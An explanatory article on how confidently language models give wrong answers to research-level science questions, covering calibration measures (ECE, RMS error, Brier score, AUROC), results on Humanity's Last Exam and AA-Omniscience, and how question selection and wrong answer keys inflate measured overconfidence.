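# Overconfident wrong answers by language models on research-level science questions

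## Confidence, calibration and confident error

Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and, in most recent models, to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. The best models now solve many problems in physics, chemistry and biology that used to need a specialist. They also get many such problems wrong, and their wrong answers tend to be as fluent as their right ones, sometimes with a stated confidence of 95%. Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct.

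Researchers usually obtain a model's confidence by asking for it. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) required every model to give an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100%. This score is the model's stated confidence, the probability it reports that its answer is right. A second language model extracted the final answer and compared it with the answer key.

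A model generates a stated confidence such as "95%" by the same next-token prediction that produced the answer, and nothing in the procedure makes the number agree with other signs of certainty, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words. At each step a model gives every possible next token a probability, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This is often impossible for commercial models because the companies do not give access to the figures, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Token probabilities also measure how likely a word is to come next rather than how likely a claim is to be true. After two pages of reasoning that end in "so the answer must be", a model can give the final letter a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning went wrong on the first page. Müller, Popovič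 and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on a single letter, so the figure hardly varies from question to question.

A model can also express confidence through wording, without giving a number, as in "the product is clearly the trans isomer" or "this is probably the trans isomer". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares wording with token probabilities across five models. The paper's figures show that wording separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did on every dataset. In ordinary use, though, most readers have only the wording to judge by.

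A researcher can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Müller and colleagues compared this measure with stated confidence on science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses. Agreement tracked accuracy well. Stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy in the instruction-trained models, and did slightly better in some reasoning models. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute on long problems, which is one reason most benchmarks still have the model state its confidence as a number.

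The confidence a model expresses also depends on how researchers ask about it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways. They asked for a score from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. If the three formats measured the same thing, their results should have correlated strongly. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, but the three pairs came out at 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the same model passed when a wrong answer carried a penalty. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected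 score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that really had a 90% chance would do better on average by answering.

Those models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. But Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that wording also affected o3, a leading model at the time. On school mathematics problems, they added a request that o3 explain its confidence score. It gave no explanations, but it stopped giving scores below 50%, and its calibration error (defined below) fell from 24% to 9% with no change in accuracy. Confidence figures therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

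### Research-level questions

A research-level question is one that needs the training of a doctoral student or working researcher in the field and that nobody can simply look up. Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how models handle such questions:

- HLE has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classics. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and a question got in only if the leading models of the time had failed on it.
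- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts with or working towards a doctorate in the field get 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question get 34%. Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198.
- CritPt, which Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, introduced, has 71 unpublished physics problems from more than 50 working physicists, who also broke them down into 190 smaller steps.

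The label "research-level" fits HLE, GPQA and CritPt unevenly. Some HLE questions test recall of very obscure facts, and GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options. CritPt is closest to research practice, but even there the physicists compared the problems to warm-up exercises for a junior graduate student. All three benchmarks have short answers that a program or another model can mark right or wrong. This makes it easier to measure confidence, but much of science doesn't have answers that can be checked this way.

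### What counts as a confident error

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence or, if the model wasn't asked to state its confidence, with no sign of doubt. The threshold for "high" is a matter of convention. For example, one HLE question is about the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds. A model that gives the wrong number and states 95% confidence has made a confident error.

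If the model had given the same wrong number with 30% confidence, the answer would be no better, but the reader would have been warned to check it. Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors. About five of every 100 answers it gives with 95% confidence should be wrong, so a single confident error is poor evidence that a model is overconfident. Better evidence is an error rate well above 5% across many such answers.

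Fabrication is a separate matter because it concerns the content of an answer. If the model supports its number with an anatomical study that doesn't exist, it has fabricated a fact, whatever confidence it states. Many confident errors involve no fabrication, such as a dropped minus sign in a derivation. To lie, the model would have to arrive at the right number and deliberately give a different one. The measures in the rest of this section use only the answer, the stated confidence and the answer key, so they cannot detect deception, and a high calibration error is not evidence of lying.

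Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Phan and colleagues estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for HLE's public questions and about 18% for a sample of questions from biology, chemistry and health. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with 95% confidence can be counted as confidently wrong.

### Calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence equals the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) set out this definition and a summary statistic for calibration in the form that most later work uses. Since few answers have exactly the same confidence, researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy.

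Let there be $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has stated confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ equals 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let bin $B_k$ hold $n_k$ of the answers, with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$ and share right $\mathrm{acc}(B_k)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the two, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_k) - \mathrm{acc}(B_k)\bigr|$$

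HLE and the tests modelled on it report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_k) - \mathrm{acc}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large distances more weight. A score of zero is perfect on both measures. Benchmarks often multiply the score by 100, so an error of 0.32 appears as 32%.

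The measured calibration error depends partly on how the answers are binned. One common method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 10 or 15 intervals of equal width. The code behind most RMS figures instead sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) gives the full procedure, with 50 answers per group. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science that follows HLE's method, uses groups of 40, and *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, uses groups of 100.

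The two procedures also handle missing confidence scores differently. If a model gives no confidence, the HLE procedure records 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, whose questions have four options, replace a refused or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. A model that often leaves out its confidence would look much worse under HLE's rule.

### Brier score and discrimination

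The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in each answer and its outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the sum and a wrong answer at 90% adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Lower is better. Suppose a model's real chance of being right is $p$ and it states $c$. Its expected score is then

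$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. Neither bluffing nor excessive modesty can improve the expected score, and statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. A guess among four options, honestly stated as 25%, scores 0.1875 on average, which makes a useful reference point. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse than that.

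Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

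$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than a coin toss. Ties in confidence matter a good deal in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three small reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that the models used a few high confidence values for right and wrong answers alike. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%.

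### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 90% confidence, and 30 of those are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 20 of those are right. Overall, it is right half the time.

With one bin for each confidence level, the first bin is off by $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and the second by $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. So

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

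$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.32$$

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{30(0.1)^2 + 30(0.9)^2 + 20(0.4)^2 + 20(0.6)^2}{100} = 0.35$$

The model gives 90% confidence to 30 of its 50 right answers and 30 of its 50 wrong ones, and uses one other confidence level for the rest. A random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and the two tie with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.24 + 0.26 = 0.5$, which means the model's confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

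The RMS error also depends on the choice of bins. Splitting the same answers into two groups of 50 puts ten of the 90% answers in the lower group. If five of those ten are right, the RMS error drops to about 0.30. A single bin would give 0.28.

The table compares the model above with three others that give the same answers, with 50 of 100 right, and differ only in their confidence. It uses one bin for each confidence level.

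| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers (30 right), 60% on 40 (20 right) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 10% on 50 (5 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% on the 50 right answers, 95% on the 50 wrong ones | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence gives no help in deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score is better than the original's because it is no longer overconfident. The model in the last row is badly overconfident by every measure of calibration, yet a user who knew its pattern could separate its right and wrong answers perfectly by accepting those given with 99% confidence and rejecting those given with 95%.

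The Brier score responds to both qualities. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathrm{RMS}^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies from bin to bin, and this variation makes sorting possible. In the worked example both bins have the same accuracy, so resolution is zero and the score is $0.10 - 0 + 0.25 = 0.35$. In the third row of the table the score is $0 - 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09$.

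Real models show the same split between calibration and resolution. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, after some rescaling, with agreement between repeated answers on 842 questions. Stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

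Miscalibration is the easier of the two faults to repair from outside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested four models and reports an ECE of between 0.16 and 0.27 for stated confidence. Fitting a curve that converted each stated confidence level into the accuracy usually observed at that level reduced the ECE to 0.03 or less. Such a conversion can't raise the AUROC, which was between 0.53 and 0.60, as long as it preserves the order of the confidence levels. It also requires questions that have known answers and resemble the ones a user will ask, and these are scarce at the edge of research.

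### Why a hard test produces a large RMS error

Let $G$ be the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report this signed figure as the calibration gap, with positive values for overconfidence and negative ones for underconfidence. It is also the weighted average of the differences $d_k = \mathrm{conf}(B_k) - \mathrm{acc}(B_k)$ in the separate bins. From this it follows that

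$$|G| = \Bigl|\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} d_k\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}|d_k| = \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} d_k^2} = \mathrm{RMS}$$

The first inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in the sum on the left, but their absolute values cannot. The second holds because the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. So the RMS error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins, provided that all the figures cover the same answers. $\mathrm{RMS}^2$ equals $G^2$ plus the variance of the $d_k$. In the worked example, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 50%, so $G$ is 0.28 and $\mathrm{RMS}^2$ is $0.28^2 + 0.0216 = 0.10$.

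A model that gets 10% of a very hard test right with an average stated confidence of 90% must therefore have an RMS error of at least 80%. That is a real failure, since its confidence should have been lower on questions this hard. But nearly all of the error comes from the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and lowering every stated confidence can close that gap. In the worked example, subtracting 28 points from each confidence gives 62% and 32%. The RMS error falls from 0.32 to 0.15, but the confidences are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Han and colleagues made the same point about HLE, where o3's error of 34% was far below that of earlier models. When they replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36%.

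Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which hosts the benchmark's public ranking, describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is close to its accuracy. The inequality shows that this condition is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because overconfidence on one half of a test can offset underconfidence on the other half and leave $G$ at zero.

### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

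Confidence can also show in the decision whether to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions from 42 fields to models that had no search or other tools. They asked for no percentage. Instead they instructed each model to answer only if it was confident, since abstention (declining to answer, or saying that one does not know) was better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorted the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the four counts,

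$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission that it did not know. Readers can easily mistake this rate for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

A model can have high accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning setting, as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 32% it didn't get right that it answered incorrectly, was therefore $22/32$, or about 69%.

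Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Jackson and colleagues tested on the original version in 2025, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Since 26% of the remaining 84% is also about 22%, the two models gave wrong answers about equally often, although the question sets differ somewhat. Fable 5.1 answered four times as many questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was more than twice as high because the rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had far fewer of those. The rate does show that Fable 5.1 seldom abstained on questions it could not answer, while Haiku usually did, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The net score and the overall share of wrong answers are better guides to how often an answer will be wrong.

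## Stated confidence on expert-level exams

The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built HLE and have published models' calibration errors alongside their accuracy since January 2025. Since then, the best accuracy has risen from under 15% to about 55%. Calibration errors have also fallen, but much of that drop follows from the rise in accuracy.

### How HLE measures confidence

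Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool and submitted more than 70,000 questions. On about 13,000 of these, the leading models of the time either failed or, if the question was multiple-choice, did no better than guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped narrow these to 2,700 public questions. Phan and colleagues then removed faulty questions and ones that a web search could answer, and added some replacements, bringing the total to 2,500. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, while physics, chemistry and biology (with medicine) together make up 27%, so an HLE score only partly measures performance in natural science.

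For the public ranking, Scale asks each model every public question and has it state its confidence in each answer. Scale turns off randomness in the output where the developer allows this. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, grades the answers against the answer key, which is sometimes wrong.

### Early results

In the first round of tests, Phan and colleagues found RMS calibration errors between 73% and 89%. Only o3-mini got more than 10% of the questions right, scoring 13.4%. Accuracy was low partly because the organisers had kept only questions that models of that generation got wrong, but this selection did not make the models state high confidence in their wrong answers.

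The first large change came in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Han and colleagues compared them with the older o1 and o3-mini, and calculated the error with random confidence scores for all four.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
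| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

In each row, the RMS error is close to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. In three rows it is at least a point smaller than the gap, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers, so differences of a few points between published RMS errors probably mean little.

The fall from 83% to 34% is far too large to explain this way. It came mostly from lower stated confidence: o3's average confidence was 38 points below o1's, while its accuracy was only 12 points higher. o1 gave high confidence to most of its answers, while o3 spread its scores almost evenly from 0% to 100%. When Han and colleagues sorted o3's answers into ten confidence levels, they found no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. A user could therefore trust o3's answers less overall but couldn't use its confidence scores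 to tell which ones to check.

On GSM8K, an easy test of school mathematics, o3 was underconfident. It got 96.7% of the problems right with an average confidence of 84%. All four models stated lower confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, which shows some sensitivity to difficulty. But their average confidence fell by only 4 to 29 points, while their accuracy fell by 76 to 88 points.

### The ranking since 2025

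When Scale updated the ranking in August 2025, the top entry had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. The University of Sydney (2026) identifies the model with that accuracy as OpenAI's GPT-5. The leaders of 2026 are much more accurate, but most have similar calibration errors. The table below combines several versions of the ranking, which Phan and colleagues started. Its last column subtracts each model's accuracy from 100%, which gives the approximate calibration error of a model that has the same accuracy but states 100% confidence in every answer.

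| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34% | 80% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
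| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Second place | November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| First place | November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

The last column shows the calibration error a model would have if it had the same accuracy but were certain of every answer. This figure falls as accuracy rises, so a model can halve its calibration error without becoming more cautious. The leader of November 2026 has an error of 39%, less than half of o1's, but its error would be only 45% if it were certain of everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is even closer to its figure in the last column, at 51% against 54%. Only o3 and the second-place model have errors below half of their figures in that column,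 and every other model's error is at least two thirds of its figure.

The full list has the same pattern. In November 2026 it had 55 entries, and the 22 with accuracy below 10% had calibration errors between 69% and 89%. Models with accuracy above 30% had errors between 20% and 57%, but the list gave no calibration error for two of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ranked fourth with 46.1% accuracy.

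### Equal accuracy, errors of 20% and 51%

In November 2026, the second- and third-place models were practically tied on accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, give or take about two points each. The second-place model had an error of 20%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in third place, had an error of 51%.

The RMS error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second-placed model's average confidence can't be much above 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is what a model would get by stating 97% confidence every time. Other patterns, such as alternating at random between 0% and 100%, could produce nearly the same error, but they would be odd behaviour for a language model. So a reader who took the stated confidence at face value would expect at most about 67 right answers in a hundred from the second-placed model and probably well over 80 from Gemini 3.1 Pro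 Preview, while both models get about 46 right.

This makes the second-placed model's numbers safer to take literally, but it doesn't follow that they are better at picking out its errors. A model that stated 66.5% on every question and got 46.5% right would have an error of exactly 20%, and its confidence would be useless for sorting (an AUROC of 0.5). Now suppose another model states 93% on half of its answers, of which 73% are right, and 89% on the other half, of which 20% are right. Its accuracy is also 46.5%, and

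$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.93-0.73)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.89-0.20)^2} \approx 0.51$$

Its AUROC is about 0.77. A user who learned that "89%" from this model was a bad sign would find it more helpful than the model with the 20% error. These cases are invented, and the real models may be nothing like them. Checking this would require the AUROC or the confidence given to each answer, and Scale's ranking includes neither.

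Even the accuracy figures depend on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measured 53% on HLE for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The Center for AI Safety gives 46.8% for the same model in the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. In Artificial Analysis' run, Fable 5's safety filters stopped it on 9% of the questions and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over, so any confidence figure from that run would reflect a mixture of two models.

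Scale and the Center for AI Safety have since released newer versions of the exam, including HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the top accuracy on HLE-Diamond was 60.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was third at 53.2%, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. These scores don't continue the series in the table because the questions differ.

### Models that answer and models that abstain

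HLE calls for an answer to every question, so it can't show whether a model would abstain if allowed. AA-Omniscience allows abstention, and the leading models of late 2026 behave very differently on it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original.

In November 2026 the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 10. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54 against Fable 5.1's 46, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered more than a third.

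Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, Fable 5.1 scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. A chemist who can test a suggestion in an afternoon might accept the extra wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who will build months of work on the answer.

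Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It wasn't among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, and its accuracy was at most about 48%. It gave 2 to 4 wrong answers per 100 questions but left at least half of the questions without a full answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was closer to Fable 5.1, with 66% accuracy at its second-highest setting and a net score of 48 at its highest.

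These figures pool questions from six domains: science, engineering and mathematics; health; business; law; software engineering; and the humanities and social sciences. The questions also test recall, and a model that declines to name an obscure compound missing from its training data may still express high confidence in a faulty derivation, because every step can resemble ones in that data.

### Confidence in long scientific answers

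The study by Müller and colleagues comes closer to that situation because its models had to reason at length. It covered up to 20 models with downloadable weights. These had 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers took 250 questions from each of seven datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to GPQA and SciBench, a set of science problems that require several equations and careful handling of units. They sampled ten responses to each prompt. Responses to GPQA questions averaged 2,403 tokens, or several pages of text.

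On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities models assigned to answer letters were less reliable for problems that needed several steps of reasoning than for factual recall. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and ended with nearly all the probability on a single letter. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options, and their letter probabilities stayed spread out and were much better calibrated. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers do not disclose enough about their training to check.

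For long answers, the researchers compared four ways of getting one confidence figure for the whole text. Agreement between the ten responses was the only one that was well calibrated across models and datasets. Stated confidence failed in most models, though gpt-oss did somewhat better on GPQA and SciBench. The other two methods failed as well:

- **A true-or-false check.** The researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and read off the probability of "true". For many models it was close to 1 nearly every time.
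- **Word-level probabilities.** This method checks how far the likely alternatives to each word would contradict the text, gives each word a score, and multiplies the scores. Over a long answer the product shrinks to almost nothing. If each of 1,000 tokens scored 0.99, the whole answer would score about 0.00004, even if every word of it were correct.

Checking whether separate attempts agree works better than the other methods, probably in part because those methods judge a single line of reasoning from within. A new attempt may not repeat an early mistake, and the disagreement then reveals the error.

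Agreement between a model's attempts is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. They saw no sign that this happened systematically in their data, but their questions had four options or a numerical answer. Such repeated mistakes may be more common in research, where a widespread misconception could lead all ten attempts to the same wrong conclusion. Deciding whether two free-form explanations agree is also much harder than comparing two numbers.

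### Figures from the laboratories

Developers also publish their own reliability figures, which can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 included a hallucination rate from an internal test, which is different from the AA-Omniscience measure of the same name. The *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traced the figure through archived copies of the announcement. It was 4.2% in the first version, 2% later the same day, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

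OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. It said its corrections were meant to best estimate the performance users would get. Variation of that size is plausible, but it is as large as the 4.2% rate itself. The two models' rates also fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in how OpenAI ran or scored the test than like chance.

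Outsiders can't tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% is due to chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that GPT-6 Astra's system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model, has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. The change would be about two answers on a 100-item test but 220 on a 10,000-item test, which is far too many to attribute to chance. The announcement also states that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, so a user on a lower setting may see more errors than the published rate.

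## How much of the measured overconfidence comes from the tests

HLE's organisers kept only questions that the models of the time had failed, and some of the exam's answer keys are wrong. Either fact can raise a model's calibration error even if the model is no less reliable on the questions people ask it.

### Selecting questions that models get wrong

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence every time and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated. If a test includes only the 200 questions it missed, the same answers give an accuracy of 0%, an average confidence of 80% and an RMS calibration error of 80%. To get a low calibration error on those 200 questions, the model would have to state a confidence close to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong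 and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

An error of 80% is the worst case for that model, because it was equally confident in every answer. Suppose instead that it states 95% confidence on half of the 1,000 questions and 65% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels. It still gets 800 right, but only 25 of its 200 wrong answers are at 95% and 175 are at 65%, so its average confidence on the questions it missed is 69%. The better a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the less overconfidence this kind of selection can create.

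HLE's filter was close to the one in the example, and the published counts put a rough limit on how much of the early overconfidence it can explain. o1, one of the models in the filter, later got 92% of HLE wrong, with an average confidence of at least 92% on those wrong answers. If its error rate was the same on all 13,000 questions that passed the filter, it got about 12,000 of them wrong. A calibrated model is wrong on 8% of the answers it gives at 92% confidence, so it would need about 150,000 questions to produce that many errors, but contributors submitted only a little over 70,000. With 70,000 questions, a calibrated model could have averaged at most about 83% confidence on those errors.

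Selection therefore can't account for all of o1's overconfidence, but the upper limit on its effect leaves only about ten points of o1's confidence unexplained. This limit allows for a model that was equally confident about every submission, and it assumes that the human reviewers didn't happen to favour questions on which o1 was most confident.

Most models on the HLE ranking took no part in the filtering, and the filter would not hurt a second model whose errors were unrelated to those of the first. For example, if this second model were also calibrated and stated 80% on every question in the original pool, it would correctly answer 160 of the 200 questions that the first model missed, and its calibration error would be zero.

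But models tend to fail on the same questions. If the correlation between the two models' errors is $\phi$, the second model's accuracy on the filtered questions is

$$0.8 \times (1 - \phi)$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, this model gets 40% right while stating 80% confidence, so the filter makes it look overconfident by 40 points even though the model was not used in the filtering. With $\phi = 1$, it does as badly as the first model.

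Phan and colleagues do not report this correlation, but their first results suggest that it was high. Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used in the filter, yet none answered more than 13.4% of the questions correctly. The submissions as a whole were easier, since the filter rejected more than four fifths of them. These four models had calibration errors between 73% and 87%, similar to those of the models used in the filter. The reply is therefore weak for the models of early 2025. It should be stronger for later models, which answer many questions that all the 2024 models missed.

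### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong also collects questions with wrong answer keys. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and the model can answer 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps the 190 that the model misses. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a correct answer to one of those is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the questions kept (50 of 240).

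In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and found that 29% (± 3.7 points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed publications. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

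One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it had ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

HLE's organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found the 18% disagreement rate. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting a question as disputed. When Phan and colleagues counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, their figure rose to 25%. Neither the 18% nor the 29% is strictly an error rate, because a reviewer who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong.

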